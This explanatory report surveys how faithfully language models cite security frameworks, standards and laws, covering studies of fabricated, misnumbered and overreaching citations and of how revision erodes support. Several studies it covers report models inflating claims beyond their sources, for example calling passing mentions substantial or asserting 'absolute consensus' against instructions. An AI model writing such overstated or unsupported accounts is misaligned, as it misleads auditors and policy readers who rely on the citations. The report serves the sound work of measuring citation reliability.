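# How faithfully language models cite their sources in security and policy work

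## What is being cited, and what does it mean for a source to support a claim?

Citation faithfulness is how well a text's claims match what its cited sources establish. In security and policy work, most sources are documents with numbered items, such as catalogues of safeguards, international standards, lists of attack methods, and laws. A bank's security manual links its log review to an item in a government catalogue, a consultant's spreadsheet matches that item to a clause in an international standard, and a policy brief cites an article of a law for a duty it describes. Language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to generate more of it, now draft all three kinds of document and add the references as they write.

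A reference of this kind is useful only if the cited item exists, has the name and number the writer gave it, and establishes as much as the writer claims. Few researchers have tested whether models meet these conditions when citing security material. Most measurements come from other text, such as answers to web questions and news summaries, and apply less well to security work.

### The documents

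A *control* is a safeguard that a security framework requires or recommends, such as multi-factor authentication or log review. A *framework entry* is any numbered item in a framework, standard, catalogue or law, whether or not it is a control.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes two of the main documents. Special Publication 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is a catalogue of controls for federal agencies and their contractors, though others may use it voluntarily. Its controls fall into 20 families with two-letter codes. For example, AC-02 is Account Management in the Access Control family. NIST continues to update the catalogue, and release 5.2.0, issued in August 2025, added three entries and revised another. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is more general. It sets out outcomes that an organisation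 should achieve, arranged as Functions, Categories and Subcategories, but does not prescribe how to achieve them.

The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 27001, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). It has two parts that writers easily confuse. Clauses 4 to 10 set requirements for managing security, and an organisation that claims conformity must meet all of them. Annex A lists 93 possible controls, which an organisation compares with its own and may exclude if it justifies the exclusion. ISO sells the text, and the Secure Controls Framework's crosswalk directs readers to buy a licensed copy for the details, so many people know the standard mainly through paraphrases.

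ATT&CK, from the US non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of what attackers do. Cybersader's *Framework standards & tools* describes its entries as running from tactic (the attacker's aim) to technique to sub-technique. Phishing is technique T1566, and phishing with a malicious attachment is sub-technique T1566.001. Threat reports cite these codes to classify what investigators saw. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications comes from a volunteer security community and names ten kinds of risk in software built on language models. Its first entry is prompt injection, where the model follows instructions contained in text that the application reads. Because the entries are risks, not requirements to comply with, a mapping from that list to a set of controls has to mean something like "this control reduces that risk".

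Duties under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, depend on who someone is and what kind of system they have. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, applies only to high-risk systems. A brief that cites Article 15 but omits the words "high-risk" wrongly implies that the article covers all AI systems.

### Who writes mappings, and who relies on them

A *control mapping* is a statement that a control, a finding or a piece of evidence corresponds to a framework entry. A *crosswalk* is a table of mappings between the entries of two frameworks. Organizations want these because the rules they follow overlap. DZone describes a global financial firm that has to meet the EU's financial resilience law, the payment card standard, an audit scheme for software suppliers, ISO 27001, SP 800-53 and US state privacy laws. Much of the work is the same for each, and the firm would like to document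 it once.

According to Lethaby's *Framework Mappings and Coverage Analysis for 21 Compliance Frameworks*, this work is done by compliance analysts, security architects, and consultants who rebuild the same table for each new client. By that account, thousands of organisations make the same crosswalks separately and get slightly different results. Auditors, risk managers, and security chiefs then use the tables to decide which requirements an organisation has already met and where to spend money.

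Public bodies write them too. The *NIST 800-53 Security Controls Crosswalk*, from North Carolina's information technology department (NCDIT), maps the NIST catalogue to the state's own manual, ISO 27001 and US health privacy rules. NIST runs a programme in which subject-matter experts define mappings and the public can look them up. In AI policy, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gives risk guidance mainly for developers of large models, but also for evaluators and regulators. A companion document maps the guidance to standards and to the EU AI Act.

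People now openly use language models for this work. *NIST IR 8477 STRM Mapping*, by austinsonger, gives AI coding assistants instructions for producing crosswalks on request. CIS Mapper uses one AI pass to research a security product and a second to classify it against a framework, with a two-stage review.

### A crosswalk is a judgement about two texts

Many crosswalks record only that two entries are related. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) call this a concept crosswalk in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, NIST's guide to mapping (IR 8477). In their example, someone has mapped a control called Identity Governance to AC-2, but the mapping doesn't show whether the two are equivalent, whether one is a component or prerequisite of the other, or whether they merely overlap. They also define three styles that are more informative.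 One records the parent-and-child structure within a single document, and the other two describe how the content of two entries relates.

| Style | Relation | When it holds between entries A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory | Subset of | B contains everything in A, and more |
| Set theory | Superset of | A contains everything in B, and more |
| Set theory | Intersects with | A and B overlap, and each has content the other lacks |
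| Set theory | Equal | A and B are the same, though perhaps in different words |
| Supportive | Supports | Applying A, alone or with other entries, can achieve B in whole or in part |
| Supportive | Is supported by | The same relation in the other direction |
| Supportive | Identical, equivalent | Same wording; same meaning in different wording |
| Supportive | Contrary | Some element of A contradicts some element of B |

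Both styles also allow "no relationship". A set-theory mapping must also state its rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing the words), semantic (comparing the meanings) or functional (comparing the results of carrying the entries out). The choice of rationale can change the relationship. For example, one CSF entry and one entry in NIST's Privacy Framework have almost the same wording about managing credentials, except that one has "users" where the other has "individuals". They intersect on a syntactic rationale but are equal on a semantic one if the two words mean the same thing in their own documents, which somebody has to decide.

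In the supportive style, a mapper can add a property describing how A helps. A certificate authority, which issues and signs digital certificates, is an *example of* a way to manage credentials, because an organisation could manage them in other ways. It is *integral to* binding an identity to a credential in the design that Scarfone and colleagues discuss. A third property, *precedes*, marks a prerequisite. Most set-theory relations can be converted into supportive ones by rule, but "intersects with" cannot, because it doesn't specify what the overlap consists of, and an expert has to examine the pair again.

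Scarfone and colleagues hold that both the person who maps prose requirements and the person who uses the mapping need to interpret them. They advise mappers to write down the purpose of a table and the reason for each row, and to have other experts review a sample. NIST is blunter about its own crosswalks on the web page for its catalogue: "Do not assume equivalency based solely on relationship tables". The role of interpretation can be harder to see when a mapping is summarised as a number. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 — SP 800-53 Coverage* puts the NIST catalogue's average coverage of 117 ISO entries at 84.5 percent. That looks like a measurement, but Lethaby, a co-founder of the project, describes such percentages as expert judgement.

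### Two meanings of "supports"

In NIST's supportive style, one entry supports another if doing the first helps to achieve the second, even "in part". A control that delivers a tenth of an outcome therefore supports that outcome. In citation, a passage supports a claim only if it is enough to establish the whole claim. A crosswalk row may therefore be correct in recording that one control supports another, yet provide no support for a reader's claim that an organisation with the first control has satisfied the second.

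*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides a usable test for the evidential sense. A sentence *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* as of time *t*. The sentence must first have a clear meaning. "He was 25 years old" can't be judged until the surrounding conversation supplies who and when, so the hearer judges the full paraphrase, that George Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives Harrison's birth date and the release date supports this, since the test permits ordinary inference and arithmetic. The time and the paraphrase both matter in compliance writing, because "it requires measurable objectives" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the standard, the clause and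 the edition.

Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to confirm that the source supported everything in an output. Misleading wording, missing context and even slightly changed details all counted as "not fully attributable". *Citation support* applies the same idea to a reference, and means that the cited passage, read in context, is enough to establish the claim attached to it.

By design, the test does not assess whether the source is true or any good, so a claim that faithfully repeats a mistaken crosswalk passes. Rashkin and colleagues tried their method on conversational answers, news summaries and descriptions of tables, and annotators could set aside any item whose source needed expert knowledge to understand. Control catalogues consist largely of text that needs such knowledge. The definition transfers well enough to security work, but their finding that trained raters without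 a specialist background reach moderate to high agreement may not.

### Five failures, from the easiest to see to the hardest

Clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 27001 is a good example. It requires an organisation to set information security objectives "at relevant functions and levels", which must, among other things, "be measurable (if practicable)". Open Security Architecture lists three NIST controls in its row for this clause. PM-01 "includes program objectives", PM-03 addresses resource planning, and PM-06 covers measures of performance. The site rates objective-setting as partially covered and lists ISO's requirement for measurable objectives with explicit plans as a gap. It presents the analysis as expert work. The row already contains two of the five failures, and a small change to it or a careless reading could produce the others.

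A *fabricated citation* points to a source or framework entry that does not exist. Suppose a model added "PM-40, Security Objectives" to the row. The Program Management family ends at PM-32, as FedRAMP's *Program Management (PM)* shows. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, reproduces the whole family there from NIST's official file. A reader can look the number up in seconds. An invented report with a plausible title takes longer to expose because there is no complete list of all reports.

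*Misnumbering* gives a real entry the wrong identifier, or a real identifier the wrong title or content. For example, clause 6.2 concerns objectives, while A.6.2, in the annex, concerns security responsibilities in employment contracts. If a model wrote "A.6.2" when it meant clause 6.2, a check that only confirmed the entry exists would miss the error. Open Security Architecture comes close to this in its row for clause 4.3, where PM-07 "helps identify system inventory". PM-07 is Enterprise Architecture, and System Inventory is PM-05. An architecture document might well help someone find systems, so the line is defensible if read loosely, but a reader who wants the inventory control will open the wrong entry. The same page pairs both controls with the right subjects elsewhere. People miscite these controls too, most often PM-9 and PM-11, according to trackr.live's *PM — Program Management*.

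Checking names by exact match can produce false errors. For example, Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* lists clause 6.2 as "Setting information security objectives with plans to reach them", which is the site's paraphrase of the official title.

In *misattribution*, the source is real and the number is right, but the source does not contain the statement credited to it. The row's remark about PM-01 is an example. According to FedRAMP's copy of the control, the security programme plan must give an overview of requirements, describe the controls, assign roles and responsibilities, reflect coordination and have a senior official's approval. The control does not mention objectives. Any sensible plan probably has them, but a strict reader would not affirm "according to PM-01, the plan includes program objectives", especially since PM-18, the parallel control for privacy, explicitly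 requires "the strategic goals and objectives of the privacy program". A checker has to read the control itself to see the problem, because the title, Information Security Program Plan, makes the remark look right.

*Citation overreach* is harder to spot because the source is relevant and contains most of the claim. In the row's gap column, ISO's requirement for measurable objectives appears without the words "if practicable". An auditor relying on that summary could treat an objective that cannot practicably be measured as a defect, although the clause allows it. Micah's *Information Security Objectives (ISO 27001)* also lists "Measurable" as a required property without the qualifier, whereas ISMS.online keeps "measurable if practicable".

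A claim can also overreach by using too strong a verb. Lethaby describes an architect who can show that AC-02 "simultaneously satisfies" ISO's access control entry, A.5.15, and requirements in two other frameworks. The project's row for A.5.15 relies on the whole Access Control family and names five of its controls, including AC-02.

The last failure is *treating a mapped control as proof that the control works*, which can happen without any false statement about a text. If the row for clause 6.2 were perfect, and PM-06 supplied everything ISO requires on measurement, the row still would not show whether a particular company has any performance measures or whether anyone reads them. Open Security Architecture maps PM-01 to 19 separate ISO entries, so a company with one approved plan on file could mark progress against all 19 without an assessor examining anything.

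The frameworks themselves distinguish these matters. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a Statement of Applicability that records whether the organisation has implemented each necessary control. NIST treats selecting controls, implementing them and assessing their effectiveness as different activities. According to a document on OMB.report, a working control must be implemented correctly, operate as intended, and produce results that meet the organisation's security requirements. CIS Mapper warns on its AI-drafted tables that a mapping is not an implementation. Even a careful comparison of the row with its two sources cannot catch this error, because the missing evidence is in the company's systems and records.

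### Memory, retrieval and the LLM judge

A model can produce "PM-06" from memory or from retrieved text. When it answers from memory, it has no copy of the catalogue to consult. Training has adjusted its internal numbers so that it continues a prompt with likely text, and it generates the identifier piece by piece, as it does every other word. When it answers from retrieved text, software first searches a document collection or the web and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The reference then points to something a reader can open, but the model may still mix retrieved wording with remembered detail in a single sentence.

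Checking references by hand is slow, so researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades a model's output. To check a citation, the judge receives a claim, the cited passage and instructions that resemble the "according to" test, and it returns a verdict such as supported, partly supported or unsupported. Because the verdicts are also model output, researchers compare a sample of them with human verdicts before relying on the rest. The verdict also depends heavily on which passage the judge receives. If it receives the text of clause 6.2, it can use the parenthesis about practicability to mark "ISO requires measurable objectives" as an overstatement, but Micah's summary alone gives it no grounds to object.

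## How often do cited sources support what AI-written reports say?

The answer depends heavily on what researchers count and what kind of text they test. The test closest to compliance work uses Chinese legal research.

### Recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined the two standard measures as part of a benchmark called ALCE. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their citations taken together. A sentence with no citation scores zero. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that are precise. A citation is precise if its sentence is fully supported and the citation either supports the sentence alone or is needed for the citations to fully support it together. To judge support, ALCE uses a language model trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

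Suppose a model writes four sentences about security frameworks:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Full support? | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM-05 is System Inventory and PM-07 is Enterprise Architecture. | The entries for PM-05 and PM-07 | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| AC-02 is Account Management. | The entry for AC-02 and a page on phishing | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 requires all security objectives to be measurable. | Clause 6.2 | No, the clause adds "if practicable" | 0 of 1 |
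| Most organisations already meet this requirement. | None | No | None to count |

Recall is 50 percent (two of four sentences), and precision is 60 percent (three of five citations). Both measures ignore how serious an error is, so the third sentence, which drops two words from a relevant clause, scores the same as one that cites an unrelated page.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) is the usual starting point for measurements of real products. It found that citations fully supported 51.5 percent of the sentences that the search engines of the time generated, the headline figure that *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites.

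Many later studies leave out uncited sentences and report only how often a source supports the claim attached to it, which can make the same report look much better. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the rate of support with and without uncited claims for several deep research agents, which are language models that search the web over many steps and write a cited report. On one set of questions, sources supported 63.6 percent of the claims for which OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research gave a citation, but 28.8 percent of all the claims in its reports.

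### Citing from memory and citing from search

Models that cite from memory often invent the source. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for academic references in 40 fields of computer science, then looked up the titles in bibliographic databases and on the web. Of the 331,809 references they could extract, 50.3 percent matched no publication. The rate ranged from 14 percent for DeepSeek's model to 95 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan. It was 60 percent in cryptography and security and 62 percent in computers and society, the two fields nearest to security and policy work. References with recent dates were the least reliable, with 99 percent of those dated 2025 invalid, compared with 28 percent of those dated 2000.

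These rates come from a harsh test. The prompt required an exact number of references and ruled out an empty list, so a model with little knowledge of a field could not return fewer without breaking the instructions. The test checked only whether each title exists, not whether the paper supports any claim. That check was accurate, since a manual review of 400 references marked invalid confirmed 98 percent of them. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

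Far fewer invented references appear in published papers. Xu and colleagues also ran 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers at AI and security conferences through the same software and checked the suspicious ones by hand. They confirmed 739 invalid citations, in about 1 percent of the papers.

Deep research agents rarely cite a page that isn't there. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. For the 11 commercial models, between 94 and 100 percent of the links opened. Search can't be credited with the whole difference between this and the 50 percent from memory, because the two teams gave their models different tasks. Also, when Xu and colleagues switched on an online-search setting together with step-by-step reasoning, the average rate of invalid references rose from 52.7 to 54.8 percent, and GPT-5's rose from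 43 to 59 percent. However, they controlled the setting through a third-party interface, which may not have triggered the full search that the vendors' own products run.

Links can also stop working after the search index has recorded them. In the data that Seo and colleagues collected, 2 to 16 percent of citations, depending on the model, pointed to pages that no longer existed. One answer about climate projections cited an excellent source, the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, but linked to a web address that the government had shut down months earlier.

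### Working links, unsupported facts

Onweller and colleagues, who work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, checked the content of cited pages, not just the links. They drew 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks and told each model to search the web and cite its sources. A program that didn't use a language model split the reports into sentences and paired each with its citation. Other software fetched the cited pages, and an LLM judge decided whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and, separately, whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

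| Model | Link works (%) | Page relevant (%) | Facts supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B (open weights) | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

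All the commercial models scored above 80 percent on relevance, but only 39 to 77 percent on facts. A reader who follows a citation will therefore usually find a page on the right topic, but often without the cited fact. Newer versions were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. The three open-weight models succeeded in producing a cited report only 17 to 40 percent of the time.

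The judge gave a sentence a zero when the page contradicted it, when the page lacked the fact, and when the verdict was uncertain, so a score of 48 percent does not mean that 52 percent of the sentences were false. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every preceding sentence that had no citation of its own, which probably lowers the scores further. If a paragraph has four sentences of the model's own analysis and ends with one cited statistic, the judge tests all five sentences against the statistic's source. Many writers don't mean a closing citation to cover the whole paragraph, though some do.

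A third problem may be that the judge saw only the start of long documents when it checked facts. Onweller and colleagues cut each source to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, for the relevance test, but they don't say whether they did the same for the fact check. Their pseudocode passes the same page content to both tests but doesn't show where the cut happens. If the cut applied to both, any fact further down the page would count as missing. This would matter a great deal for a source like SP 800-53, which runs to hundreds of pages.

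Seo and colleagues used finer categories and a much larger sample. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, including those on information security and law, to ten models with web search in March and April 2026. After they had fetched the cited pages and removed unusable items, they had 761,495 pairs of a cited passage and its source. An LLM judge, which agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 200, sorted them into five groups:

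| Verdict | Meaning | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source contains the main claim | 61.2 |
| Amplified | The claim is more certain or more general than the source | 7.1 |
| Contradicted | The source concludes the opposite | 1.1 |
| Misattributed | The source has related content, but in another context | 6.1 |
| Fabricated | The main claim is nowhere in the source | 24.5 |

The word "fabricated" is misleading here, because the pages are real. Most of these cases are misattribution (see section 1). The "amplified" group is citation overreach. Seo and colleagues exclude it from their headline failure rate of 30.6 percent, which covers only the last two rows. If everything short of "supported" counts as a failure, the rate is 38.8 percent.

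Even 7.1 percent may be too low an estimate of overreach for compliance purposes. The judge's instructions were to focus on the main claim and accept summaries that omit details, but a careful auditor would not treat "if practicable" as a detail. The sample also contains few of the documents that security writers cite most, because PDF files were among the most common reasons the software failed to retrieve a page.

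The two studies share several models but give them very different scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 41 percent of its pairs fail in the test by Onweller and colleagues and 13 percent in the one by Seo and colleagues. Onweller and colleagues used long reports and the stricter rule, while Seo and colleagues used mostly shorter answers and the looser one. Both found that Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better than GPT-5 Mini, so the ranking of some models may be more dependable than any single percentage. The ranking still calls for caution because Seo and colleagues took the cited text directly from Anthropic's and Google's structured output, but for OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity they took two sentences around each citation mark, which can include text the citation was never meant to cover.

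Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 citations per answer, so even with a low failure rate per citation, 63 percent of its answers contained at least one claim that the cited source did not support.

A faithful citation can still point to a poor source. Seo and colleagues rated each type of publisher by subject, so a personal blog scores badly on medicine or law but acceptably on cooking. They found that 27.1 percent of citations were to unsuitable sources, rising to 38.3 percent in medicine, law and finance. Only 8 percent of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42 percent were unfaithful. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 30 percent and 12 percent. A security report with faithful citations to unsuitable sources might accurately repeat a vendor's blog post about ISO 27001, along with any mistakes in it.

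### Does more searching help?

One might expect an agent that reads more pages to cite them better. Onweller and colleagues tested this on two models by changing the maximum number of tool calls, the individual actions such as searches that an agent may take. These are the percentages of cited facts that the judge found supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
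| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points, almost four-fifths of its starting value, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 22 points, a little over a quarter. Onweller and colleagues describe the average drop as "approximately 42%", but it is 42 percentage points. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 percent throughout, so the agents kept finding pages on the right topic.

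The size of the fall is much less certain than the table suggests, because Onweller and colleagues do not report how many sentence-citation pairs lie behind each row. The percentages imply only a minimum number of pairs, which is 14 for a score of 78.6 percent and five for 80.0 percent. If Claude's first score rested on five pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38 to 96 percent. GPT-5.4's later scores rest on more pairs, since its results on links and relevance require at least 96 pairs at 10 calls and 118 at 150 calls. A tiny sample is therefore unlikely to explain the drop from 46 to 17 percent between those two settings, though sentences from the same report are not independent of one another.

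The rule about closing citations could also account for part of the decline. If agents that search more write longer paragraphs with one citation at the end, more uncited sentences are checked against a source that was never meant to support them. Onweller and colleagues do not report the number of sentences per citation at each depth. Their depth experiment is also hard to reconcile with their main experiment, in which they say the frontier models made between 73 and 211 tool calls. If that is a count per report, GPT-5.4 should have scored 17 to 37 percent based on the depth results, but it scored 48 percent. The number of questions is also unclear, since success rates such as 83.3 and 96.7 percent are impossible with 130 questions but fit 30 per model, or a multiple of 30.

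Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, one of several possible explanations discussed in section 6. They also observe that the models that cite most tend to score worst on factual accuracy. In Seo and colleagues' data, however, the share of unfaithful citations fell from 34 percent in answers with one to five citations to 28 percent in answers with more than 20. Their comparison mixes models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cites heavily, is among the most faithful. A decline with search depth seems likely in these two models, but the evidence does not show that answers with more citations generally have worse ones.

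### Laws and court cases

Laws, like security frameworks, have conditions, exceptions and successive versions, and writers cite them as authority for what someone must do. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, gave seven systems 72 Chinese legal research tasks and scored every citation of a law or court case on three questions:

- *Existence*: can a checker find the law and the article, or the case? A law that is no longer in force, or not yet in force, gets half marks.
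- *Fidelity*: does the report describe the source correctly? A minor omission costs nothing, and the omission of a key condition costs half.
- *Applicability*: does the source support the claim at that point in the report? An inference that goes further than the source gets half marks.

The trust score is the average, across citations, of the three scores multiplied together. One report cited an official-sounding "Public Data Management Regulation" that nobody could find. Another cited a real appeal judgment and said the court considered a property arrangement to be a gift contract, but this was one party's argument, which the court had rejected. A third claimed that gifts of property in divorce agreements are exempt from the ordinary rule on revoking gifts, and cited Article 186 of the Contract Law. That article exists, but it sets out the ordinary rule and contains no such exemption. Checking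 only whether the cited sources exist would catch just the first of these errors.

Average scores across the seven systems ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 for existence, 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity and 0.89 to 0.92 for applicability. These scores include partial credit, so 0.92 does not mean that 92 percent of citations were right. The trust score ranged from 0.72 to 0.91.

The systems scored higher for describing laws accurately than for citing laws that exist, partly because of how the scoring works. When there is no source text to compare, Li and colleagues give full marks for fidelity and applicability by default. For example, the only court case GPT-5 cited in all its reports scored 0 for existence and 1 for both fidelity and applicability. The three scores are multiplied, so such a citation still gets 0 overall, but the average fidelity scores are too high. The effect is largest for court cases.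 A Qwen deep research system cited 158 of them and averaged 0.77 for existence and 0.80 for fidelity. If every case that could not be found received the default, the cases that do exist averaged only about 0.74 for fidelity. For laws, the same system averaged 0.92 for existence and 0.96 for fidelity.

Systems that cite little also get inflated trust scores, because a report with no citations receives a perfect 1. Farui, a commercial legal product, had the highest trust score but covered less than half of what the tasks required.

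Li and colleagues then varied the search tools available to one model, Qwen3.6 Plus. A search tool for laws raised its trust score slightly, from 0.77 to 0.80. Adding a tool for court cases increased the number of cases it cited from 4 to 146 and gave its reports much more legal evidence, but the trust score fell to 0.74. Adding general web search did not change the score. So access to the right database did not guarantee that the model would use it properly, and most of the new risk came from court cases, which were the harder type of source.

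They also gave the results of their checks to a model and had it revise the reports. Feedback on existence alone raised the trust score from 0.74 to 0.81, and feedback on all three questions raised it to 0.89. Some of that gain came from deleting court cases, since their number fell from 146 to 104 with the first kind of feedback and to 74 with the second.

### What happens when someone asks for changes

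Revision without such feedback can badly damage a report. Policy briefs and security reports usually go through several drafts, but most tests score only the first. Chen and colleagues had deep research agents write a report and then sent one request for changes, which a language model had written in the style of a user. Some requests were for missing content, and others were only for a different format, such as bullet points or clearer sections. A third kind told the agent only to reflect on its report and revise it.

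The agents carried out more than 90 percent of the requested edits on average, but citation support usually fell. For OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 9 to 20 percentage points after a request about format alone, depending on the question set. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research fell much further, from 75 percent to 8 percent on one question set, after being told only to reflect and revise. DR Tulu, an open system trained for this kind of writing, changed by no more than 6 points in any condition. The agents also lost or weakened 16 to 28 percent of the content they had previously covered.

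These agents run on models from 2025, and later models may revise more carefully. The large differences between the agents suggest that much depends on how a product handles its earlier sources when it rewrites. An editor who checks the citations in a first draft can't assume that they still support the claims in the final one.

### Models from the summer of 2026

The support rates for web reports above all come from models that predate the summer of 2026. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models that July and August, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They did not calculate what share of claims the sources supported, so the study gives no comparable rate for these models. They did check references and quotations against 102 articles on a weather pattern called the Spanish plume, which one of the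 researchers had already reviewed by hand.

Invented references had almost disappeared. The five web searches the team scored and the three literature syntheses contained none, although two search reports gave real articles the wrong titles. A sixth search, by Google's NotebookLM, listed an article that does not exist, but the team had excluded that search because the tool used the benchmark's own data.

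Quotations were mostly accurate as well. When the team supplied the articles and asked for a supporting quotation from each, all 100 quotations from OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) were word for word and cited the right page. All 101 from Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) were genuine, but three had the wrong page number. NotebookLM altered the wording in 7 of its 101. In its synthesis, it also credited one article with a sentence from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

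The tools were much worse at judging how substantially a source discussed the topic. Eighty-four of the articles mention the Spanish plume only in passing. Codex classified 79 percent of these as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77 percent and Claude Code 40 percent. This error resembles citation overreach, because it would lead a reader to think that far more research addresses the topic than does. Checking quotations would not reveal it, because they could all be accurate. The syntheses had a similar fault. The prompt told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, but NotebookLM still wrote of "absolute consensus". One of the two expert reviewers noted that all three tools became unusually confident when describing agreement in the literature.

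The study covers one topic, with one run of each tool per task.

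## How often do models give the wrong number or name for a framework entry?

The best systems of 2026 nearly always name the right article when they can search the text of a law, but they miss the right paragraph more often. A model working from memory alone may describe an entry that does not exist. The tests behind these findings cover the EU AI Act, ATT&CK, a public list of software vulnerabilities and Chinese law, but not SP 800-53 or ISO/IEC 27001, so the rates are only a rough guide to errors in control mappings.

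### Naming articles of the EU AI Act

In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) tested eight systems on 110 open-ended questions about the EU AI Act. They ran the test as a public challenge for the German company regenold. Four companies and one university lab entered specialist assistants without seeing the questions beforehand. The other three systems were general-purpose products used as baselines: GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with software that retrieved five excerpts of the Act for each question, and an unnamed model with built-in search.

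Each system had to return an answer and a separate list of references in a fixed format, such as "Article 50.4". The benchmark compares that list with an answer key, which one expert wrote and a second reviewed. If *E* is the set of references in the key and *F* is the set that the system gave, the scores for one question are:

- Reference correctness = 100 × |*E* ∩ *F*| / |*E*|
- Reference conciseness = 100 × |*E*| / (|*E*| + |*F* \ *E*|)

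Correctness is the percentage of expected references that the system found. Conciseness falls with every reference the system cites that is not in the answer key. A system that cites nothing therefore scores 0 for correctness and 100 for conciseness. The benchmark averages both scores over the 98 questions that have at least one expected reference.

*Loose* correctness compares only the article or annex in each reference, so Article 26.1 counts as Article 26. *Strict* correctness also compares the next level down, usually a paragraph.

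One question concerns a company that already uses a high-risk AI system. It has a new use in mind that its lawyers consider free of risk, and it asks whether it can go ahead and whether it must keep logs. The key contains only Article 26.1. GPT-5.5 with retrieved excerpts cited Articles 12, 13, 25 and 26 and Annexes I and III. Its scores work out as follows:

- Loose correctness is 1/1, or 100, because Article 26 is on the list.
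- Strict correctness is 0/1, or 0, because the list does not specify paragraph 1.
- Conciseness is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17. The benchmark does not count "Article 26" as an extra, since it is a less specific form of the expected reference, but the other five are extras.

The eight systems had these average scores, with and without an objection from the user:

| System | Loose, no objection | Loose, objection | Strict, no objection | Strict, objection | Conciseness, no objection | Conciseness, objection |
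|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 95.4 | 95.9 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| Ansvar AI | 98.8 | 97.6 | 95.7 | 93.5 | 57.5 | 65.5 |
| Antifragile AI | 92.4 | 92.6 | 70.8 | 72.2 | 50.9 | 49.9 |
| Anonymous company | 81.0 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 61.6 | 41.1 | 47.8 |
| Anonymous university lab | 87.5 | 76.4 | 66.0 | 51.3 | 68.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-5.5, retrieved excerpts (baseline) | 98.5 | 98.5 | 90.5 | 90.3 | 53.2 | 54.1 |
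| GPT-5.5, web search (baseline) | 99.1 | 97.6 | 89.7 | 82.3 | 52.3 | 59.3 |
| Unnamed model with search (baseline) | 83.0 | 85.7 | 53.6 | 58.4 | 48.9 | 57.3 |

Every system scored lower when it had to give the right paragraph as well as the right article (strict correctness) than when the article was enough (loose correctness). GPT-5.5 with web search fell from 99 to 90 percent, and the unnamed baseline fell from 83 to 54 percent. Among the specialised systems, Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three baselines on strict correctness, but the other three entrants scored well below both versions of GPT-5.5.

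In the version with an objection, the user said the first answer seemed incorrect and might contain hallucinations, then asked the question again. Only the second answer counted. Strict correctness fell by 15 points for the university lab's system and by 7 for GPT-5.5 with web search, but rose by 5 for the unnamed baseline. Virgolin and colleagues suggest that an objection can prompt a system to improve a poor first answer. These conversations also began with a fixed set of questions and answers about the Act, so the changes may not be due to the objection alone. Each system gave only one scored answer per question in each version, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

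### Expected articles and supporting articles

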